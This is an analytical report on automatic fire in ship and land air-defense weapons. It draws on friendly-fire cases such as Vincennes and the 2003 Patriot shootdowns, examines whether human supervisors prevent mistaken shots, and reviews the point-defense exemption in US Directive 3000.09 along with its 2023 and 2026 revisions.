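A captain who reduces the risk that a gun will fail to fire usually increases the risk that it will fire wrongly, and vice versa. Stark's gun was in stand-by, where it was no danger to friendly jets but could not stop an Exocet. Jarrett's was in automatic and ready for a missile that nobody on board had noticed, but it fired at chaff instead. Manual mode is a compromise between the two only if someone is at the panel. If Stark's gun had been in manual with nobody at the panel, the result would have been the same as in stand-by.

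Restrictions on where a gun may fire involve a similar trade-off. For example, a rule might forbid firing within two degrees of either end of a friendly ship. For a 180 m ship 3 km away, the rule would close off a little over 7 degrees, or 2 percent of the horizon. Five such ships in different directions would close off about 10 percent. The rule would protect those ships from stray shells, but the gun could not fire at a missile approaching through a closed sector. Ships could avoid the problem by staying more than 5.5 km apart, out of reach of each other's shells, but escorts often sail close to a larger ship to protect it more easily.

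The tradeoff between the two errors applies when the crew's preparation and information stay the same, but better preparation can reduce both. If Stark's crew had called the operator back, radioed the jet early and turned the ship, they would have improved their chances against the missiles without making a mistaken shot much more likely. Cheng Kung and Yūgiri could likewise have used longer cables or stricter rules for releasing the gun without losing protection in a real attack.

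Correcting a failure to fire can still push crews toward firing wrongly. After the attack on USS Stark, the Navy told commanders in the Gulf that they did not have to be shot at before responding, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Less than fourteen months after the attack, USS Vincennes shot down an airliner over the same waters. These two events cannot prove that the new guidance caused the second disaster, but such guidance makes that kind of mistake more likely.

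Mistaken shots can also happen without an automatic weapon. In October 1992, the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga mistakenly launched two Sea Sparrows, short-range defensive missiles, at the Turkish ship Muavenet during a NATO exercise. Muavenet was about three miles away, and the missiles hit its bridge 17 seconds later, according to the Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*. Five of its crew died. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter with a longer-range missile, as The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* describes.

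### Four wrong shots in how many hours?

Outsiders cannot work out from the four Phalanx accidents how often automatic fire goes wrong, because navies do not publish how long their guns spend in automatic mode. Suppose an average of 500 guns were in service over 40 years, or 20,000 gun-years. If each gun spent 10 hours a year in automatic mode, the total would be 200,000 hours, or one accident every 50,000 hours. If each spent 500 hours a year, there would be one accident every 2.5 million hours. A captain might accept one accident every 2.5 million hours for a whole deployment, but one every 50,000 hours only in a battle.

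Even with an exact count of hours, four accidents would be too few to calculate a precise rate. If such accidents happen independently, the true average over the same period could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten. It is also unclear whether all four belong in the calculation, because the reports mention automatic mode only for Jarrett, and a sailor may have authorized the gun to fire on the other three ships.

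Three of the four accidents happened in exercises, where crews fire live rounds with friendly ships or aircraft deliberately close by. Accidents are more likely there than on a quiet patrol, so these four are not a fair sample of ordinary use either. A battle might be safer in one respect, because nobody tows a target past the ship, but more dangerous in others, because ships launch chaff and crews act on false warnings, as they may have done off Kuwait.

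Near misses would be more informative because there are probably many more of them. They would include each time an operator pressed hold-fire after a gun in automatic mode began tracking a friendly helicopter, and each time a sailor using manual mode rightly ignored a recommendation to fire. Navies may keep records of these, but there is no public count. There is also no public count of the opposite kind of near miss, in which a gun was in stand-by with nobody at the panel, as on Stark, but the approaching jet flew past without attacking.

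## Does a human supervisor prevent mistaken shots?

The US definition of an operator-supervised weapon assumes that a person watching an automatic weapon can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. To do that, the person has to realize in time that the computer is wrong, often with only that computer's display to go on. The inquiries into one shootdown at sea in 1988 and two on land in 2003 show how hard this is. Stopping a wrong shot rarely leads to an inquiry, so these cases are a one-sided sample, but the inquiries are detailed enough to show why people failed to step in.

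### USS Vincennes had the right altitude

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. Seven minutes later the crew fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. The captain made the decision to fire. The ship's one working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode but had hold-fire on, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

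The ship's data tapes show that Aegis correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed steadily to 13,500 feet and sent only a civilian transponder code. But the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward them.

The F-14 label came from a flaw in how the crew queried transponders. An operator selected the airliner's track soon after takeoff, but the range setting for the query stayed on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds instead of moving with the track. A military aircraft on the ground there may have answered. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague added the label to the large screen the captain was watching.

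The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A petty officer then began calling out that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he expects.

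Cox (2018), who directed the US Navy's history office, gives a simpler explanation in *The Fog of War*. Cox writes that the airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and that the computer had given the old number to a Navy jet descending toward its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The official investigators ruled out a mix-up of track numbers on the data link between ships, but their timeline partly supports Cox. It shows a sailor briefly selecting track 4474, which was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380.

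Whichever explanation is right, a glance at the correct display would have exposed the error. The officer advising the captain on air defense had the altitude on a console in front of him, but he relied on what the petty officer was shouting. The captain's large screen could not show altitude. Another officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. But the captain was also directing a gun battle, and his ship was heeling over in hard turns because one of its guns had jammed. He decided to fire 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat.

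The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. It was climbing gradually and gave off no fighter radar signals. According to Cox, he kept this to himself because he assumed that the crew of Vincennes, which had much better radar, knew more than he did.

The investigators concluded that the captain of Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. This is good evidence that a person can make a weapon system less accurate, but it does not show that automatic fire would have been safer. Aegis could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter. A doctrine statement written for sea-skimming missiles would not have applied to Flight 655, which was flying too high, but one covering any aircraft that approached without a friendly military reply would have.

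### A Tornado that looked like a missile

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer was wrong and the crews trusted it. Patriot is a land-based missile system with two modes, which John Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, has studied Patriot crews since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's work on the shootdowns.

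At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it heading directly at them. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen instantly.

The crew had about one minute to decide, whereas the operator of a ship's gun has only seconds. The Ministry of Defence found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the jet had been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

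They also had little information that could have made them doubt the classification. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so it did not answer the encrypted query known as Mode 4. The battery could not use the simpler Mode 1 query, which worked with all coalition aircraft, because it had not loaded the codes. The British inquiry counted the missing codes as a factor, although Mode 1 would also have failed if the whole transponder had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and had no wider view of which aircraft were flying where.

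The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, several of which did not involve the Patriot crew. For example, the planners who set the return routes had not accounted for the batteries' locations. The US investigation found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both findings can be true, because a crew that follows every rule can still hit a friendly jet if the rules require it to trust a faulty classification.

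The accounts differ on how automatic this shot was. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, while Hawley traces both of the 2003 accidents to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The difference probably mattered little here, because the crew were judging the same symbol on their screen whether they had to approve the shot or only had to let it happen.

### The order that fired at a Navy jet

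After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units switch their launchers to standby but leave the system in automatic mode. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look at each target before anything could fire. Two separate settings now controlled the weapon:

| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorizes it |
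| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley believes that the interceptor, searching for the missile with its own seeker, found one of the jets instead and hit it, killing Lieutenant Nathan White.

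In its official summary, US Central Command said instead that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile, and that the center then ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). But according to the summary as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the center ordered the battery "to launch status", which fits Hawley's account of a misunderstood order.

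Central Command's version also shows how a second report can mislead. The second battery reported the missile seconds after the first, and the agreement made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. Suppose that before any report the odds of a real missile are 1 to 100, and that a battery is 50 times as likely to report a missile when there is one as when there isn't. After one report, the odds are 1 to 2. A second, independent report raises them to 25 to 1, which might well justify firing. But if the same interference caused both reports, the second adds nothing and the odds stay at 1 to 2. The operators could not easily tell whether the reports were independent.

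A report quoted in the AI Incident Database describes Patriot operators who saw spurious missile tracks on their screens and wondered whether they were real or "a figment of a computer's imagination". Such doubt helps only if the operator can settle it before the time to fire runs out.

An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not destroying the interceptor in flight. The board thought the director had enough evidence to do so, but Hawley considers this hindsight. If an interceptor averages 1,000 m/s and the target is 20 km away, the director has 20 seconds to realize that an order to get ready has led to a launch, work out that the target does not exist and give the order to abort. Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody.

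### What changed after 2003

Patriot did well at its main job in Iraq, which was shooting down ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of its nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But the panel criticized the Army for setting Patriot up for heavy missile attacks and then using it among many friendly aircraft. With 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, the units could have tracked friendly aircraft up to 2.5 million times. At that number, even a one-in-a-million failure would be likely to happen two or three times.

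The panel found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same problem for years, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes did not reliably share tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, and new software, displays and training to give operators more control. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended that every aircraft test its transponder with a control authority after takeoff.

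The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, responded immediately by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

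The Army also added a layer of oversight to engagement decisions, put cases like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to question the computer's classification. But the courses barely got longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. According to Hawley, crews in operational tests of new Patriot software kept making the same kinds of mistakes, particularly when events did not go as scripted. Because these crews were not under the stress of war, the tests are in one respect more informative than the accidents, though Hawley does not say how often the mistakes occurred.

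### Twenty-three hours of boredom

Hawley argues that automation changes the operator's job into one that people do badly. Instead of controlling each step of an engagement, which keeps him aware of what is happening, the operator mostly watches. After the 2003 accidents, the general in charge of the Army's air defense school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

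Crews were bored because real missiles were rare. Iraq's nine missiles arrived over about 30 days. If each had involved two of the 60 fire units, at least 42 units would have had no real missile to engage during the whole campaign. Their crews still had to be ready at any moment, including at 2:48 in the morning. Hawley writes that people cannot stay that alert for long, and that an operator who has been out of the process is slow to notice a problem and even slower to take over.

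Operators also learn not to check a system that usually works. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without verifying it or to overlook a problem that the computer has not flagged. The Patriot crews learned some of this bias in training. The Army told them to trust the system, and its own inquiry criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley believes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

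Patriot's design made it even harder for operators to step in. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was almost no friendly traffic and a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error. In this mode, operators had few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking over completely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, Army guidance said not to use automatic mode. The Army changed its mind after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds because the missiles left too little time for manual control.

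Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, so he has some reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticized how the Army had trained crews to trust the system, which makes his account more convincing. He also says automatic fire is clearly necessary against a large missile attack, when a supervisor who interferes too much could be as dangerous as one who trusts the computer blindly.

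*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) sets three conditions for a supervisor's control to be meaningful. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the computer's decision. The crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of these conditions. The crew of Vincennes had plenty of information about the airliner but did not check it during a gun battle. A well-designed display can therefore help only if someone has the time and attention to look at it.

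### How much a second check is worth

A supervisor's value depends mainly on whether he and the computer make different mistakes. Suppose a computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 40,000 flights, it would shoot at four friendly aircraft if nobody intervened.

If a supervisor has flight plans and a radio link to air traffic controllers, and catches nine out of ten of these errors, the expected number of mistaken shots falls from 4 to 0.4. A supervisor who has the same stop button but sees only the computer's symbol might catch one in ten, which would reduce the number only to 3.6.

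A supervisor can also stop shots that should be fired. Suppose the well-informed supervisor wrongly cancels one in twenty shots at real missiles. In an attack by ten missiles, he would let through an average of 0.5 missiles while saving 3.6 friendly aircraft, which is worthwhile in a crowded sky. In an attack by 200 missiles with hardly any friendly flights, he would let through an average of ten missiles and save almost no aircraft. The figures are invented, but they show why the Army could be right to want automatic fire when missiles are many and friendly flights are few, yet wrong to rely on it when the sky is crowded with friendly aircraft.

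### Three jets over Kuwait

The usual reply to critics of automatic fire is that people also shoot down their own side when no computer is involved. The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait may be a good example. They went down on the night of 1 March 2026, US time, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean missile batteries or fighters, and said that an investigation was under way.

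New Lines Magazine wrote in *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) that the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot, a ground-based missile system, and treated the case as a warning about software. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets, citing three people familiar with the initial reports. The War Zone could not confirm this but found it plausible, because the visible damage to one jet and the survival of all six crew members suggested small air-to-air missiles.

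The claim about the Kuwaiti fighter was still uncorroborated in June, according to *Iran conflict 2026*, a report by Binnie (2026) for the defense publisher Janes. By then, Iranian pilots had said on state television that their own raid had caused the confusion, but they had an obvious interest in taking credit.

If the fighter account is correct, a trained pilot made the same mistake three times in a row, with no automatic fire involved. That would weaken any argument that having a person control each shot is enough to protect friendly aircraft, but it would not show that a Patriot in automatic mode would have done better in the same conditions. Comparing them would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each correctly left alone, and nobody has published those numbers.

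Human and technical failures can also be hard to separate. *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) reports that key systems had been failing for weeks before the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

### Stopping the second mistake

A supervisor is better able to prevent the next mistaken shot than to stop one already under way. Suppose a battery in automatic mode mistakes three friendly jets for missiles and fires at them 20 seconds apart. If a distress call from a friendly pilot reaches the operator 30 seconds after the first launch, he cannot save the first jet and may be too late for the second, but he can prevent the third launch. The call is reason enough to stop firing, even if he doesn't know why the computer is wrong. Without a supervisor, the battery could keep firing until it ran out of targets or missiles.

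The supervisor can also choose the mode in advance. He may know that friendly jets are due back at three o'clock, that the transponder codes are missing or that the radar has been producing false tracks all night. Any of these is a good reason to require human approval for a while, even if he can't predict which track will be false. He can return to automatic mode when a large missile attack is likely and the friendly aircraft have left.

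A human supervisor usually cannot judge each shot with only a few seconds and the computer's own classification to go on. More time helps only if the supervisor can use it to get different information, for example by calling the air controllers or checking a second sensor that isn't affected by the same interference as the first. Even a supervisor trained to know when to be suspicious still needs that information to identify the object a symbol on the display represents.

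Changing a weapon's settings is a reliable safeguard only if everyone who can change them back understands what the weapon will then do. Putting the Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost stopped them from firing automatically. This safeguard failed on 2 April because the officer who ordered the launchers back to ready either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were still in automatic mode.

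## Which rules permit automatic fire, and on what conditions?

The commanders who put Patriot's launchers on standby in 2003 were improvising during a war. The United States had no written policy on weapons that choose their own targets until November 2012, when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it revised in January 2023. The directive is the clearest public statement of when a military accepts automatic fire, because it exempts supervised point defenses from its strictest requirement and states the limits of that exemption.

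The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the amount can vary with the weapon. For a ship's gun, a captain's decision to switch to automatic mode may be enough. The directive bans no type of weapon, as Horowitz told reporters when the revision came out, according to Breaking Defense. It also doesn't require a human "in the loop", though Horowitz complained in 2025 that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders kept saying it did.

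### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

In practice, the directive mainly determines who must approve a weapon before the military can build or use it. Under the 2023 text, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

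In the first review, the officials check that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and that if it can't, it will stop or request input from an operator. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they want realistic tests, a display that trained operators can readily understand, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

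The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised defenses of bases, ships and vehicles with people in them
- supervised defenses of uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming

A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes does not qualify for the first exemption, even if crews almost never use the autonomous one. A new gun like Phalanx would therefore need either the point-defense exemption or a senior review.

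An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and trained operators. The military must also watch for changes in where and how it uses the weapon that would require more tests. This duty addresses the mismatch between Patriot's design and its use in Iraq in 2003. But Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption when it protects a base from ballistic missiles, so the three senior officials would not have to check whether anyone had done the extra testing.

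Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. Its guidance must require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. There is no public collection of these decisions, and when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the review process, a spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon.

### The point-defense exemption, phrase by phrase

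The exemption applies to *operator-supervised* weapons. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design lets an operator stop it, so the Phalanx on USS Stark would have qualified even on the night its operator left the room. Another paragraph requires commanders to use weapons in a way that fits their design, training and doctrine, and leaving the control panel unattended probably would not meet that requirement. But the exemption sets no minimum crew or time for a supervisor to react.

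The weapon may select only *materiel targets*, which are objects, not people. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, makes a similar distinction. A crewed aircraft still counts as materiel because the condition applies to what the weapon aims at, not who is inside. Both jets that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 were materiel targets by this definition.

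The weapon must also provide *local defense*. The directive's glossary does not define the term, and the flow chart meant to help officials apply the rule omits the word "local". A gun with an effective range of 1.5 km clearly provides local defense, but it is much less clear whether a cruiser does when it fires a long-range missile to protect another ship 50 km away.

The purpose must be *to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks*. "Intercept" and "attempted" imply that an attack has already begun, so a weapon that seeks out enemy launchers before they fire would not qualify. The attack needs to meet only one of the two conditions. A single rocket-propelled grenade fired at a tank is time-critical, and a swarm of slow drones may be a saturation attack. A lone, slow drone detected early seems to be neither, but the directive doesn't define either term by a number of seconds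 or targets.

This vagueness matters because the exemption depends on how the military *intends* to use a weapon. Officials can buy a gun to defend against saturation attacks, and a commander may later find it convenient to leave it in automatic mode against single drones. Under the directive, senior commanders may not allow this without specific approval. In practice, an officer at the base would have to notice that the attack no longer fits the exemption's description.

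Finally, the weapon must be protecting people, either at a fixed installation or on board a ship, aircraft or vehicle. The directive gives no reason, but a plausible one is that the lives a weapon may save can justify the risk it creates. Suppose that during one deployment an automatic gun has a 1 in 1,000 chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft with two people aboard, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping a missile that would have killed 30 sailors. On average it kills 0.002 people and saves 0.03. If the same gun is on a vessel with nobody aboard, the risk to the friendly aircraft is the same, but the gun saves only the vessel. That might justify the risk if crewed ships depend on the vessel's sensors, but the case is much weaker.

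### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2023 revision made the point-defense exemption noticeably wider than it was in the Department of Defense's 2012 text. Pentagon officials played down the revision. Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news article, that the core of the directive had not changed, and Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change". That description is fair for the review process. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review without explaining how to get one, and that the new one put the mechanics in place.

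| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of exempt defenses | Anything except humans | Materiel | Little change |
| Position of the weapon | On board the platform, or in static defense of the installation | May also be elsewhere, linked by a network | Loosens the requirement that the weapon be close to what it protects |
| What it protects | Crewed platforms and installations | Also deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Loosens the requirement that people be in danger |
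| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start choosing targets | No specific rule | Removes an explicit safeguard |
| Limits on each engagement | Time | Time and geographic area | Tightens |
| Urgent waivers | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception | Loosens, although a separate duty to conduct legal reviews remains |

The change to "materiel targets" does not loosen the rules for point defense in any important way. The 2023 text replaced the 2012 description of what the weapon could not select with a description of what it can, but both allow it to target missiles, drones and crewed aircraft.

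The addition of "networked" defense is more significant. Under the 2012 text, the gun or launcher was on the ship it protected or formed part of a base's static defense. Under the 2023 text, a launcher 30 km from a base can qualify if a network connects it to the base's defenses. The launcher must still serve local defense, but "local" now seems to describe what the weapon protects rather than where it is. The people near that launcher may be in no danger and may know little about what is flying near the base.

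The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels requires supervision and materiel targets, but it omits both "local defense" and the words about time-critical or saturation attacks. Read literally, it is therefore broader than the exemption for crewed ships. A supervised weapon that destroys enemy launchers before they fire would need senior review if it protected a crewed destroyer, but might not if it protected an uncrewed boat. The drafters may not have intended this, and officials could prevent it by reading "defending" narrowly.

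Supervision is also less reliable on an uncrewed vessel. A sailor on a frigate can reach the hold-fire control by hand, but the supervisor of a robot boat depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. The 2012 text specifically prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting targets that no operator had chosen if the link failed. The 2023 text has more general requirements instead. Designers must guard against several causes of failure, including jamming, and a weapon with any autonomous mode cannot use the semi-autonomous exemption. But an autonomous weapon that defends the boat can use the new exemption, and the text does not specify whether the weapon must stop firing when its supervisor loses contact.

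The following cases show how the two versions differ. Each assumes a supervised weapon that selects its own targets.

| Intended use | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| A frigate's gun against sea-skimming missiles | Exempt | Exempt |
| A base's gun against people approaching the fence | Senior review | Senior review |
| A launcher 30 km from the base it protects, against a missile raid | Probably senior review | Exempt if the defense counts as local |
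| A gun that protects the uncrewed boat carrying it | Senior review | Exempt |
| A base's gun against a lone, slow drone detected early | Doubtful | Doubtful |

### The rewrite of 2026

The 2023 version of the directive may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it. A few months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

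The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no new version had appeared by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text without publishing it. The 2023 exemption is therefore the latest one known to the public, and nobody outside the government can be sure it will stay the same.

The memorandum addresses automatic fire only indirectly, without mentioning point defense or repeating the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, while keeping systems "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A gun with an operator and a hold-fire control would easily meet that definition, but so would many attack weapons, if someone could monitor and stop them.

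Point defense could lose its special status even if the wording of the exemption stayed the same, because the exemption matters only if the review it avoids is demanding. If the Pentagon made senior review quick or optional for every autonomous weapon, an attack drone could reach the field about as easily as a ship's gun. The Pentagon is already trying to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons through separate guidance, described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

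The rewrite could also change what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This would suit networked defenses, because a review of the launcher alone could miss an error in the sensor that directs it. Just Security argued in July for a more modest update to the existing definitions.

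The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive. CSIS describes this as the first fixed revision cycle, although the 2012 version already required the Pentagon to reissue it, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, and otherwise it would expire after ten. Yearly reviews are useful if the technology changes quickly, but they could also make the rules harder for crews to learn. Patriot's history shows the danger of soldiers misunderstanding a recent change.

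Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that a country hosting American forces might respond by restricting their bases or flights. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

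This argument is strong for air defense, because crews often work among allied aircraft and over allied towns. The British Tornado's transponder failed by accident, but an enemy could produce false tracks deliberately. However, the letter came before any draft was public, so it describes what a bad revision could do but cannot show that the Pentagon planned one.

### What Congress has added

Congress has not changed the exemption, but it has added a reporting requirement for waivers. Under the 2023 directive, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. According to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal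 Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, the requirement also covers any directive that replaces the current one.

The law lets Congress learn of a waiver but not veto it, and the military could use a weapon for weeks before the notice arrives. The law also does not cover exemptions. An exempt ship's gun does not need a waiver, so the Pentagon could interpret "local defense" very broadly without having to notify Congress. If a new directive abolished the senior review, the Pentagon would have no waivers to report.

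The same section adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress already required on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports could reveal more than the waiver notices do about how the Pentagon classifies its weapons, if enough of their content is made public.

In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe its aim as making sure that people keep that authority as the military uses more AI. The committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but they will become law only if the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. Provisions often change or are dropped before then.

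The effect of such a provision on point defense would depend on its wording. If a person had to authorize each use of lethal force, Phalanx's automatic mode might become unlawful whenever its target could have people aboard. Current practice could continue if the law only required a person to be responsible for the decision to use the weapon, because a captain who selected automatic mode would comply. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" fits this second reading better.

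### Other countries' formulas

American allies use different words for similar ideas. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists three policy formulas among Australia's coalition partners, including the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment." Britain's policy, published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this may mean real-time supervision or control through limits people set in advance. Phalanx and Aegis doctrine statements fit the second option almost exactly.

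In 2015, two advisory councils to the government of the Netherlands, which makes Goalkeeper, defined an autonomous weapon as one that people decide to deploy, that then selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria, and whose attack people cannot stop once it has begun. By that definition, a gun whose operator can stop it arguably isn't autonomous, though the United States would class it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The councils also wrote of a human in the "wider loop", because people decide whether to deploy the weapon and choose its target criteria.

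In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China proposed a much narrower definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, with five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it can learn by itself in ways people do not expect. Phalanx has neither characteristic. A ban that used this definition would not cover existing point defenses, and probably not most attack weapons either, since a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch.

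France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partially autonomous ones that remain under a commander's control. None of these policies would require a navy to give up automatic fire against missiles. Governments that say they oppose "fully autonomous weapons" can still disagree about whether the guns on their own ships are autonomous.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on a draft text since 2023. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

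Drafts from 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This description does not distinguish defense from attack, so Phalanx in automatic mode seems to fit it, unless the word "lethal" excludes a gun meant to hit missiles.

A weapon that fits the description would not necessarily be illegal. The drafts followed a two-tier approach, which prohibits weapons that nobody could use in line with the law of war and regulates the rest. The proposed measures included limits on the types of target, the length of an operation and the area it covers. A captain can meet all three by setting a gun to engage only fast inbound objects, for one hour, within a few kilometers of the ship. These limits would be harder to meet with a weapon that searches a large area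 for many hours.

Supporters of existing defenses might still prefer an explicit exemption like the American one, because it would remove any doubt about whether Phalanx is legal. But governments would have to agree on what "defensive" means. A country could describe a long-range weapon as a defense of its border, or an attack on a missile launcher as the defense of a city. Limits on targets, time and area are harder to evade this way.

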